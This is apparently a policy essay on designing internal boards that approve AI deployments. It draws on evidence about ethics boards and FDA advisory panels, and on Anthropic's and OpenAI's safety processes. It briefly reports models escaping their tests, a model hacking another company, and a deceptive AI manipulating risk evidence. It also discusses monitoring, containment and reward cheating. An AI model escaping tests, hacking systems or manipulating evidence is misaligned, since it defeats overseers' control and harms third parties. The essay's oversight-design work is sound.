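IRB members mostly read the researcher's or sponsor's own account of the study, in the study plan, consent form and supporting documents, so they have to find any gaps themselves. Members of an FDA advisory committee get a briefing paper from the sponsor and another from FDA staff, who can reanalyse the trial data. Where the two papers disagree, members know what to ask about.

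The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how well IRBs do this (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Its undercover investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators wrote a deliberately vague study plan and sent it to three commercial IRBs.

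One of them, which ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies as Coast IRB of Colorado, approved the study. Coast asked the company to simplify its consent form to a fifth-grade reading level, then voted unanimously in favour. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The company had falsely told Coast's members that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and they took this to mean that they didn't need to assess the risks further. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. Coast also approved the study without seeing the animal tests mentioned in the study plan.

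The second IRB noticed the same reference to animal tests and asked for the results. Its manager worried that the device could cause infection or sepsis, and an employee called the plan "junk". The third IRB asked for the diagram the surgeon would use to record incisions. One of its members later told investigators that the plan contained no evidence that the device was safe to implant, and that the board had voted unanimously to reject it. The GAO withdrew both applications because its investigators lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions.

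Three IRBs are too few to estimate how often such boards fail, and the GAO chose these partly for their light initial paperwork. Outright fraud is also less likely when a company reviews its own model. But honest teams make mistaken claims too, and asking for the underlying evidence, as the two stricter IRBs did, can help catch both. At Coast, one unchecked sentence from the applicant removed the need for a risk assessment, and a sentence like "The model has already passed its security tests" could do the same at an AI company.

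None of the three IRBs questioned the researcher's fake CV or medical licence. Representatives of one of the two stricter boards said a federal registration number on the company's website had made the company look credible, but HHS had issued that number without checking the facts in the application. Coast said afterwards that it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system. A second analysis would have protected it better, because someone would have been responsible for checking the claims.

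### What Anthropic and OpenAI put in writing

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats it assessed and describe each one. It must give the test results and other evidence for every model covered, and discuss how well the safeguards work. It then assesses the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the argument relies on competitors' models being just as risky, the company must also compare its models with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

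Anthropic's experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The colleagues' comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the directors and trustees. An objection can therefore reach the decision-makers even if the drafters disagree with it, and a deployment board should copy this practice.

Risk Reports come too late to be the material the board reviews before deployment. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. If it determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model throughout. In the next report, Anthropic must examine whether the decision to deploy still looks reasonable, which is useful for learning from past decisions but too late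 to prevent a bad one. Formal outside review also comes late, because reviewers receive the report around the same time as the directors and trustees, after the executives have approved it.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply earlier. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A Chinese news summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out what the documents should cover:

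- **Training.** The team looks for flawed exercises that would reward the model for cheating, and tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** The team secures both the isolated environment and the infrastructure that runs it, and has people keep trying to break in.
- **Monitoring.** The system must catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

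Another employee then looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI was still implementing these practices when it published them.

The dissent report is the closest thing at either company to the FDA staff's paper. Its value will depend on what its writer can see. A writer who sees only the finished case can find a bad inference in it, but may never learn of a test that the training team ran and left out.

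### The minimum file

These precedents suggest five things that a board should have before it votes.

1. **The exact question.** The file should state what a yes would permit and what a no would prevent.
2. **The proposed use and permissions.** Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given context, and for an agent the permissions are much of that context. The file should list the model version, the users, every system that the agent can read or change, the longest unsupervised run, and who can stop it.
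3. **Evidence for and against.** This includes failed tests, tests that nobody ran, and unresolved objections from staff.
4. **A second analysis by people who did not build the model.** They need access to the model and the raw records, and should choose some of the tests themselves.
5. **Conditions that would void the approval.** These should be events that someone can observe, such as a monitoring failure lasting more than an hour or a change to the model's permissions.

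The third item asks a team to supply arguments against its own request, and a company under pressure may not want to hear them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security. The executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A file written by the testing team and approved by those executives could easily have left the emails out. Staff therefore need a way to add an objection to the file without their managers' permission.

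The second analysis requires the most resources, and a small company may have few people able to do it. The analysis doesn't have to repeat every test. The applicant could mark the claims that would change the conclusion if false, and the analysts could start with those. At Coast, that would have meant checking the FDA clearance. The analysts also need to be careful about using the model under review in their work. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the evidence may be suspect because a deceptive system could have manipulated it.

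Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, discovering a problem that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause all affected training immediately. Anthropic instead commits to either keeping its safeguards as the Risk Report describes them or tracking and reporting noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. A board should prefer OpenAI's rule, because its members approved the deployment with particular safeguards in place.

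### How the question changes the vote

Suppose a team wants a coding agent to work for eight hours without supervision and to change the company's main code. The team has tested it in one-hour runs and found nothing wrong. After reading the file, all five board members see no sign of danger, but none of them believes that one-hour tests can establish what the agent will do over eight hours.

The wording of the chair's question determines what happens when evidence is missing. If the chair asks, "Is there evidence that this deployment would be unsafe?", all five members vote no and the agent starts work. If the chair instead asks, "Does the file show that this deployment is acceptably safe?", the same members, with the same beliefs, vote no and the agent stays off.

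The second wording suits a deployment board better because the team, unlike the board, can run longer tests. It will cause more false refusals, but in this example a refusal delays the team by the time needed to run some eight-hour tests.

It is clearer to ask the board only about the agent's safety and leave the decider to judge whether the benefits are worth having. If the board is asked "Should we deploy this agent?", one member might vote no because the tests were too short, and another because the agent would not save much time. The decider would see two votes against and could not tell whether better tests would change either one.

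A precise question can also mislead if it leaves out inconvenient evidence. In 2020, the FDA asked its advisers to consider one favourable trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab without regard to another that had found no benefit. The applicant can propose the wording, but the board should be able to change it before the vote. In the example, the members could replace "eight hours" with "one hour", and the same five people could then approve the agent on the evidence they already have.

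## Writing approval criteria: what the inconsistency of ethics boards shows

If approval criteria require a deployment to be "acceptably safe" without saying how safe that is, board members will fall back on their own standards, and the verdict will depend partly on which members are present. IRBs have worked with loose wording for decades. We can see the effects in medical studies that run at many hospitals, because each hospital's own IRB traditionally reviewed the same study plan, or protocol. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, calls these trials "gorgeous natural experiments".

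The experiments mostly measure consistency, or whether boards give similar files similar verdicts. They provide less evidence about accuracy, or whether the verdicts are right, because nobody knows the right verdict for most protocols. Still, if two boards reach opposite verdicts on the same protocol and no difference between their hospitals explains it, one of them has probably made a mistake.

An AI company will have one board instead of dozens, so the evidence of inconsistency between IRBs applies to it indirectly. The board's membership will change, single reviewers will handle the smaller cases, and members will forget earlier decisions. Its decisions could therefore differ from one meeting to the next, as they do between IRBs, though probably by less, since the meetings share a chair and habits.

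### Approval and refusal

Ethics boards seldom reach opposite verdicts. By 2007, 26 published articles had reported differences between boards that reviewed the same protocol, in Europe and the United States. All 26 found differences in the clarifications and revisions that boards wanted, but only five described some boards approving what others rejected.

*Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol* (2001) followed the protocol for an American asthma trial through 44 IRBs. Every board eventually approved the basic plan, including who could take part, what treatment they would get and what data the researchers would collect.

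This is less reassuring than it sounds, because IRBs rarely refuse a protocol outright. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes a year in which a teaching hospital's IRB received 168 new protocols. The board rejected none and deferred 13. Researchers resubmitted nine of the deferred protocols, which were then approved, and dropped the other four. A comparison that counted only refusals would have missed the four that were dropped. Many comparisons also survey only the sites that took part in a study, so they leave out any site whose board refused it.

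Protocols with known faults make a better test of review boards. For a 1982 study, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz wrote three, each with serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. They sent all three to 32 institutional review boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards reviewed them. According to the National Academies, the boards' judgements varied and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms but did not consistently find the same faults in them.

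The chair of one participating board disputed the conclusions, partly because they didn't think IRBs were responsible for judging scientific design. If other boards took the same view, some of those approvals came from a narrow idea of the job, and the members may have seen the flaws. Research ethics still hasn't settled whether boards have this responsibility. In *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit*, Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB, says that federal regulations set a general structure but leave boards to decide how to apply it. An AI company can settle the matter by stating in its criteria that judging safety tests is part of the board's job and that bad test design is a reason to refuse approval.

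Some comparisons also find opposite verdicts more often than the 2007 count suggests. *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, a small controlled comparison, found that three British committees reached consistent decisions on only 11 of 18 applications.

### Level of risk

The most detailed evidence comes from research on children. Under federal rules, an IRB can approve a study that offers the children no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or a "minor increase over minimal risk". The rules define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations, but they do not define a minor increase.

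For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 IRB chairs, 84% of those eligible. They asked each chair to sort procedures into three levels of risk, assuming that the procedures would be done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table gives some of the results. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the chance that two randomly chosen chairs would disagree about whether the risk was too high for an IRB to approve without a direct benefit. That calculation excludes "don't know" answers, and the table does not show them, so its rows do not add up to 100%.

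| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Chance that two chairs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% | 18% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% | 33% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% | 42% |
| Electromyography (a test of muscles and nerves) | 9% | 44% | 41% | 49% |
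| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% | 48% |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% | 31% |

The chairs mostly agreed on the blood draw and agreed fairly well on the lumbar puncture. On electromyography, they disagreed about as often as if each had tossed a coin, which would make any two chairs disagree half the time. Boards most need criteria for intermediate cases like this one.

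The drug study is the most informative row because the interviewer told the chairs the risk, a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and no other adverse effects. For most of the other procedures, chairs could have disagreed because they had different ideas of what might go wrong. Here they knew the size of the risk and still disagreed about how to classify it, so more data would not have helped them.

Shah and colleagues think that many chairs misjudged the drug study's risk. They say its risk of death for a child is about the same as that of a single rush-hour car trip across town. A car trip is unlikely to be that dangerous. At 1 in 100,000 per trip, a child driven to and from school on 180 days would have about a 1 in 280 chance of dying each year. The chairs who rated the study as riskier than daily life may have judged everyday risk more accurately than the researchers did.

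The survey is also limited because chairs answered alone, without consulting a specialist, and a full board might agree more after discussing the case. An expedited review, however, depends only on one person's judgment of what counts as minimal risk.

Chairs also disagreed about what could justify a risk. Official guidance told IRBs not to count payment as a benefit, yet 10% of the chairs said it would count as a direct benefit to the children. Another 60% would have counted extra psychological counselling, which most commentators exclude. Members of an AI board could disagree about safeguards in the same way. One might accept a promise from staff to watch an agent closely, while another might accept only a control that works when nobody is watching. The approval criteria should therefore list which safeguards count.

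### Type of review

When ethics boards disagree about a study's risk, they also give it different amounts of scrutiny. *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, by McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, compared how 31 IRBs handled one study of cystic fibrosis. The boards rated its risk from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to the full board.

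*IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that Elaine Larson of Columbia University and colleagues found an even wider spread among 68 hospitals taking part in a study of nurses' working conditions. Fourteen hospitals considered the study exempt, 12 required a full board review and most of the others expedited it. The researchers thought expedited review was correct, based on their reading of federal guidance. Approval took between one and 303 days.

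The expedited reviews took a median of 30 days, compared with 25 for full-board reviews. Marjorie Speers, who ran an accreditation body for research programmes, suggested that a few people might be handling a large workload, or that a reviewer working alone might be less confident about deciding. If an AI company sends small changes to a single reviewer, those reviews could also take longer than full-board reviews if the criteria don't help the reviewer say yes.

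Some differences between countries come from their rules rather than from committees' judgement. *Ethics review roulette*, an editorial, describes a trial of a leaflet to help older patients take part in decisions during visits to their doctor. The trial needed no ethical review in Austria, France, Germany or Switzerland, but had to go before full committees in the UK, Belgium and Slovenia. This case is therefore little evidence of how consistently people apply the same rule.

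### Changes demanded

Boards differ most in the changes they ask for. In the asthma trial, eight of the 44 IRBs approved the application with few or no changes, while the average across all sites was 3.5 changes. IRBs at 91% of sites asked for changes to the consent form. In the cystic fibrosis study, IRBs required between one and four separate consent forms, and ten of the 31 did not require researchers to ask children for their agreement.

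Some of these differences matter a great deal to study participants. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) examined 16 IRBs that had approved the same trial, which compared two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent altogether. Five let researchers obtain consent by telephone, and three let them enrol prisoners.

Federal regulations list the basic elements that a consent form must contain, so a board could have checked each form against the list. Only three of the 16 approved forms had every element. Six lacked one, and two lacked four. The list was specific, so vague wording can't explain the omissions. A company that writes precise criteria will still need someone to check each file against them line by line.

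The changes a review board demands may not improve what it reviews. The National Academies describe a 1970s survey of 61 institutions, whose IRBs often altered consent forms. On average, the altered forms were not significantly more readable or complete than the originals. The Petrie-Flom Center mentions researchers who spent more than $100,000 in staff time, mainly going back and forth with local IRBs that wanted to add their own standard wording.

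When IRBs reach the same verdict but require different changes, the disagreement may do little harm if the changes are mostly to paperwork. Such disagreement matters more for AI boards because their conditions determine how long an agent can run, which passwords it holds and who can stop it. Two boards could both approve the same coding agent, one for an hour in an isolated copy of the code and the other overnight in the company's live systems. A count of approvals would show agreement, even though the boards had permitted very different risks.

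### Why boards disagree

No study has established the main cause. The Petrie-Flom Center's commentator knew of no research that "really gets to the root cause of this variation". But the comparisons make some explanations more likely than others.

Vague terms are the best-supported explanation for the inconsistency, because the chairs in the survey disagreed even when they knew the exact risk of death. The federal definition of minimal risk did not solve the problem, although 62% of the chairs said they relied on it "a great deal". The definition explicitly covers routine physical tests, yet 70% of chairs rated an allergy skin test, which Shah and colleagues regard as routine, above minimal risk. Some chairs may have been thinking of how anxious the test makes children, and there was little data on that, so missing evidence may also be part of the explanation.

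The same survey gives only weak evidence that members' backgrounds explain the inconsistency. A chair's profession, sex and years of IRB experience did not significantly predict the ratings, and neither did having a paediatrician on the board. Age did predict them, with chairs aged 60 or over more likely than those under 50 to put several procedures in a lower category, but the estimates are very imprecise. For lumbar puncture with sedation, the older chairs' odds could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 17 times as high.

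Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but these studies offer little evidence for it. Larson, who also sat on an IRB, worried that boards were becoming overcautious because they were afraid of missing something, but this is one experienced person's impression. At an AI company, the pressure could easily favor approval instead, since members will hear immediately about a model they delay but may never hear about a bad one they approve.

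IRB members often explain the differences by saying that communities have different values. In *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members from 34 research institutions chosen by their federal funding. The interviewees supported local review, and several said that it reflected local values, but none gave a clear example of values that differed between communities. One administrator used Timbuktu as an example rather than a US community. A rural chair said that patients there were harder to recruit, but explained that they were less familiar with research and had to drive up to three hours.

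The interviewees wanted to defend local boards, so their lack of an example is significant. Klitzman attributed the differences more to each institution's history and culture, and to the personalities of chairs and outspoken members. The interviews can't prove that values never matter, and *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* notes that nobody had published systematic data on the question. But British evidence points the same way. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) analysed 54 letters that three committees had sent about the same 18 applications. The committees raised informed consent most often and community considerations least often.

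Interviewees could show that they had local knowledge. One IRB reviewed a study of parenting skills that could have helped poor mothers most. Its members knew that the hospital chosen for the study accepted only private patients, which the protocol did not mention, and they urged the researchers to recruit more widely. An internal AI board should have this advantage over outside reviewers. Its members may know, for example, that a supposedly isolated server shares a password with the main one. Such knowledge belongs in the written record, so that a verdict does not depend on whether the one person who knows about the server came to the meeting.

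If personalities and each board's habits explain much of the variation, a company with a single board might get verdicts that are consistently too lenient. Nobody would notice, because there would be no second board to disagree.

### Whether boards should agree

Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* defends differences between IRBs' decisions. A treatment that might leave people unable to exercise hard is a bigger risk to soldiers than to most elderly patients, so an IRB serving a military base could reasonably judge it more harshly. Informed people also disagree about what counts as minimal risk, so there is no reason to expect committees of them to agree. On this view, the real problem is secrecy, because decisions look arbitrary to outsiders who never learn the reasons for them.

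The example of the soldiers justifies different verdicts only when the facts differ. A company can write the relevant facts into its criteria, for instance by treating an agent that handles customers' medical records as riskier than the same agent sorting test data. The board should then reach the same verdict on the same deployment, whatever day it meets.

Different reviewers notice different problems. The 22 boards that read Goldman and Katz's deliberately bad consent forms found different faults, so combining their lists would probably have caught more than a typical board caught alone. But an applicant normally goes before only one board. Variety among reviewers is therefore useful only if their findings are combined before the verdict, either by putting different kinds of people on the same board or by having several reviewers read the file separately. If those people sit on different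 boards, the result for the applicant and for everyone the decision might harm depends on which board gets the file.

The defence is also limited, as its author accepts, because some boards may consistently underestimate risk, and pressure to publish or financial interests can create demand for those boards. Inside a company, a team might similarly wait until a lenient reviewer is on duty. Allocating cases by rota would make this harder, and clear criteria would reduce the benefit of waiting.

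Since 2016 the US National Institutes of Health has moved towards having a single IRB review each multi-site study it funds. This stops hospitals' boards from visibly contradicting each other over the same protocol, but it doesn't clarify what "minimal risk" means for the board that remains.

In *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993) asked whether anyone should expect consistent standards in fields that are in constant flux, such as AIDS research at the time. AI changes faster than that, and a board that treated this year's model exactly like last year's might be making a mistake. Boards should instead aim to give similar verdicts to similar files that arrive in the same month, and should announce and date any change in their standards.

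### Anchor examples

None of these studies tested whether boards given better criteria agree more than other boards. The studies support a diagnosis, and everything that follows is inferred from it. The closest to such a test is the ten-university pilot in which investigators classified their own studies. Its results suggest that concrete questions can help, but it did not compare them with vague ones, and it tested applicants rather than boards.

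The first improvement is to define each level of risk with examples as well as a description. A member who can't say whether a risk is "moderate" can often say whether it is greater or smaller than one of the examples. The table gives illustrative levels for one hazard, an agent acting on systems it has no permission to use.

| Level | Anchor example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent edits an isolated copy of the code, and a person reads each change before anyone uses it | This hazard does not prevent approval |
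| Moderate | The agent changes the main code in working hours, under live monitoring, with someone on duty who can stop it | The board can approve, with the monitoring and the duty officer as conditions |
| High | The agent works overnight with passwords to shared systems, and nobody has tested whether the monitoring would catch misuse | The board refuses until someone has run the test |

The chairs' ratings suggest that the examples should sit close to the line between two levels, ideally one on each side, with a sentence explaining why each falls where it does. A list of obvious cases would add little, since everyone can place a blood draw. Before a team is waiting for the answer, the board should debate cases such as whether the overnight agent would be rated moderate or high if it had a tested monitor but no one on duty.

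An anchor should describe what reviewers could have known at the time. For the break-in at Hugging Face, "a model that hacked another company" would be a poor entry, because no applicant will describe a proposal that way. A better entry would be "a hacking test with reduced safeguards, in an environment that nobody has tried to break out of", which a reviewer can recognise in an application.

The baseline must also stay fixed. In the survey, 6% of chairs rated a lumbar puncture without sedation as minimal risk for sick children who had already had many, against 2% for healthy children. The difference was small but statistically significant, and some chairs had apparently applied a looser standard to children already used to the procedure. An AI board could do the same for a team that already runs risky agents. Fixed examples make this shift easier to spot, provided that somebody has checked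 them, because a wrong number can easily pass for common sense, as the car-trip comparison shows.

### A rating for each hazard

Members should rate each hazard before anyone proposes an overall verdict. For an internal agent, these hazards might include harm to outsiders, damage to the company's systems, tampering with a successor model, evasion of monitoring, and deliberate misuse by an employee.

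If members answer only one overall question, each may vote yes assuming someone else has checked the monitoring. The ethics boards' agreement about the flawed consent forms was similarly shallow, because they objected to the same document but to different faults in it. Rating each criterion separately would show where members differ. If they disagree about tampering in file after file, the criterion for tampering probably needs rewriting.

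Rating risk first should also make it harder for members to choose a rating that justifies a decision they have already made. Under the paediatric rules, a board that wants to approve a study without direct benefit has to rate it as no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, and the wording doesn't prevent the board from choosing that rating just to allow approval. Members who have already written down "high" will find this more awkward, though they can still do it.

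The highest hazard rating, not the average, should determine what the board does next. If a deployment scores 1 out of 3 on four hazards and 3 out of 3 on tampering with a successor, its average is 1.4, which looks low even though the deployment could corrupt the next model.

### Reasons and past decisions

IRBs must explain their refusals in writing. A deployment board should also explain its approvals in writing, because a false approval can do more damage than a false refusal and is the decision people will most want to reconstruct. A few sentences are enough for each hazard that members rated moderate or high. They should name the anchor the board compared the case with, the evidence it relied on, and any fact that would change the rating.

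Written reasons let other people check whether a difference between committees was justified. Researchers could compare the three British committees' concerns because the committees had put them in letters. The Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics proposes routine review across IRBs and public comment on their decisions. A company won't publish its reasons for approving an unreleased model, but it can show them to directors and outside assessors.

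The reasons should go into a file of past decisions that staff can search by what an agent can do, such as "write access" or "runs longer than eight hours", since the name of last year's model will mean little to a new member. Before the board meets, someone could pull out the past approval and the past refusal most similar to the new case. Members can depart from both, but they should explain why. A single reviewer would benefit even more from the file, having no colleagues to ask.

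The precedent file is the least tested of the proposals. If the board makes a mistake early on, the file makes the board more likely to repeat it. Researchers who conduct interviews already complain that IRBs standardise too much, and an AI board could likewise force an unfamiliar system into the nearest old category. The board therefore needs to be able to overrule past decisions openly, and should recheck old entries when models gain a major new ability. If an approved agent later causes an incident, staff should add that to its entry, so that anyone who cites the approval also sees how it turned out.

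## Choosing members and protecting their independence

Precise criteria still leave room for judgement, and a member who gains from an approval may use it to favour the applicant. Researchers have looked for this bias on FDA advisory committees by comparing the votes of members with and without financial ties to drug companies. The results are a reason to exclude people with some kinds of financial ties from a deployment board. They don't show who should choose the members, which also matters because a company can pick people who have no conflict of interest but whose votes it can predict.

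### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues examined the records of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of voters disclosed one, most often consulting work, a research contract or grant, or an investment. Only 1% of committee members recused themselves.

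Lurie and colleagues found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict of interest and voting. When they recounted the votes on specific drugs without the conflicted members, the margin became less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but the majority decision never changed.

This is only partly reassuring for a company. FDA panels are large enough that one or two biased votes seldom decide the result, but on a board of five they could. Recounting without the conflicted members' votes also can't remove what those members said before the vote, which may have influenced their colleagues.

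A larger study suggests that the kind of tie matters. For *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ reliably from those with no ties. The effect was by far the largest among members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone.

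The table converts the published odds ratios into probabilities, assuming that a member with no ties has an even chance of voting yes. The last column is for a five-member board made up entirely of one kind of member, who vote independently and need three yes votes to approve.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance that one member votes yes | Chance that the board approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 50% |
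| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 54% | 57% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 68% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 83% | 96% |

Employees of an AI company have ties to the applicant and usually to none of its competitors, so they most resemble the people in the bottom two rows of the table. At the FDA, members without ties diluted the effect. An all-employee board has no such members, and a modest bias in each member becomes a larger bias in the board's decision.

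### Why the correlation may not be causal

The figures in the table would be a fair forecast only if the ties caused the votes. A drug company tends to hire advisers who already think well of its drug, and some of them would have voted for it without being paid. Statistical adjustment can't fully remove this problem, because nobody recorded what members believed before the company hired them.

The result for members with several ties is just as ambiguous. The influence of money from rival companies might cancel out, or several companies might want the same respected experts, who were never partisan. The estimates could also be too low, because the study relied on ties that members reported and the FDA's screening may have kept out people with the largest stakes.

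Either cause makes the panel friendlier to the applicant, but the remedies differ. If money changes members' minds, they should give it up. That will achieve little if companies select people who already agree with them, in which case someone other than the applicant should choose the members.

### Payments that come later

Conflict rules mostly cover ties that exist at the time of a vote or shortly before it. *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), Charles Piller's investigation for the journal Science, examined later payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs that the agency approved between 2008 and 2014. In federal payment records covering almost four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted to approve, or from competing firms. Of those, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven received more than $1 million.

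The investigation showed that large payments after service were common, so a member could reasonably have expected one. A declaration form that asks only about current income would not reveal that expectation. The payments don't prove that anyone voted with a reward in mind, because leading specialists attract industry money however they vote, and the investigation had no comparison group of similar doctors who had never served.

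### Ties on institutional review boards

The evidence on IRBs covers how many members have industry ties and whether they disclose them. For *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (2006), Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 893 members at 100 academic institutions, and about two thirds replied. Of those who replied, 36% had had at least one relationship with industry in the past year. About 15% had a tie to a company whose protocol, or whose competitor's protocol, came before their board. Only 58% of that group said they always disclosed the tie to an IRB official, and 23% said they never did.

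Most respondents had never thought that a colleague's industry ties had improperly affected a decision. This is weak evidence of impartiality, because members can't easily tell a biased vote from an honest one and tend to think well of their colleagues. When Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014, about a third of members still had industry ties, but more of those with conflicts said they always disclosed them.

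A company can easily improve on self-reported disclosure. It already has records of who reports to whom, which teams worked on a model and what each person's bonus depends on. Someone working for the chair could check these records before every case and ask members only about matters the records don't cover, such as friendships and job offers.

### What strict exclusion costs

The usual objection to excluding people with conflicts of interest is that they often know the most. In 2007, Congress made the FDA cut back the waivers that let conflicted experts take part, but in 2012 it removed the caps on waivers after complaints that seats were staying empty. A study that the FDA commissioned from Eastern Research Group in 2007 found that members with waivers tended to score higher on its measures of expertise. The agency had some interest in that result because it wanted recruitment to be easier,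 but the finding is believable because companies hire people for their expertise.

The reply applies even more strongly to AI. The people who trained an unreleased model are likely to understand its behavior best, and few outsiders have ever worked with anything similar. A board that excluded the model's developers would probably miss problems that they could have easily explained.

Board members with a conflict of interest can share what they know without voting. IRBs let them answer questions but do nothing more. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology allow slightly more on the panels that write their guidelines. A panelist with a relevant tie, including one to a competitor's product, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites this rule as a standard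 that AI evaluators should meet. The IRB rule looks safer for a deployment board, because a model's lead developer could dominate an open discussion even without a vote.

### Who appoints members and who dismisses them

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that employees of companies regulated by the agency would no longer serve as official members of its advisory committees, wherever the law allowed this. Industry representatives on these committees had no vote, which limited the effect of the change. That year the FDA also took questions about menopause treatments and antidepressants in pregnancy to panels it had assembled outside the advisory committee system, where the usual requirements on balance and conflicts of interest did not apply. Strict rules for existing committees do little to protect independence if an agency can choose a new panel for each question.

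The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is the starker case. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, writing in the Wall Street Journal that "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued the committee. But a JAMA study that August by Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from more than 40% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024.

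The members had been serving overlapping terms, which normally stop one administration from quickly replacing the majority. When Kennedy's department announced the dismissals, it said that without them the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, including prominent critics of American vaccination policy. In December 2025, although the evidence on hepatitis B had changed far less than the committee's membership, the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for all babies, which had been the policy since 1991.

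Fixed terms don't protect members if the person who makes the final decision can end them early. A conflict of interest rule can also become a pretext for removing people whose conclusions are unwelcome. A company could make that harder by having members with a conflict sit out only the case it affects. Dismissal from the board would require a written reason, such as a serious breach of confidentiality, and a vote by directors who did not bring the complaint.

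A chief executive can remove members less visibly than by mass dismissal, for example by declining to renew the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A single longer, non-renewable term would prevent this, and members could not win reappointment by pleasing anyone. However, the board would regularly lose its most experienced members.

### The same ties inside an AI company

Almost every insider will have a financial tie to the company through its shares. Shares can give members a reason to refuse a deployment as well as to approve it, because a disaster would lower the share price. Suppose that refusing a deployment would cut the company's value by 1%, and that approving it could lead to an incident that cuts the value by 20%. A member who cared only about the shares would refuse if the chance of the incident was above 5%. But 5% may be far too high a chance of, say, an agent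 hacking a hospital, because the hospital's patients would bear most of the harm and the share price reflects only the company's losses.

A bonus for launching on time is a worse conflict of interest than owning shares, because it pays out only if the board approves the model. Nobody who stands to receive such a bonus should vote. The same rule should cover bonuses for research targets that staff could reach only by using the model under review, even though these aren't formally tied to a launch.

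The FDA studies can't measure the effect of reporting lines, because FDA advisers don't normally report to a drug company's head of product. A member of a company's review board may well report to the executive who wants the model deployed. Recusal works badly in this case, because a large project could require every employee on the board to step aside. It would be better to choose employees from other parts of the company, such as security or legal, and have a committee of the company's directors set their pay and review their performance while they serve.

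Friendship is harder to write a rule for. AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers have worked, studied or lived together. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers count family relationships, romantic relationships and shared living arrangements as close personal relationships. These are easy to check, but the list leaves out a former co-author or best friend whose project is up for approval. Members could name such people when a file arrives and let the chair decide whether they should take part in the review, though some friendships would still go unmentioned.

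The prospect of a future job can create a conflict of interest similar to those in the Science investigation. An outsider on the board may hope for a post at the company, and an insider may hope to run the team whose model is under review. A required one-year gap between serving on the board and taking such a job would reduce this conflict, but it would also put off some good candidates, particularly younger researchers, for whom a year is a long time in this field.

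### Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers

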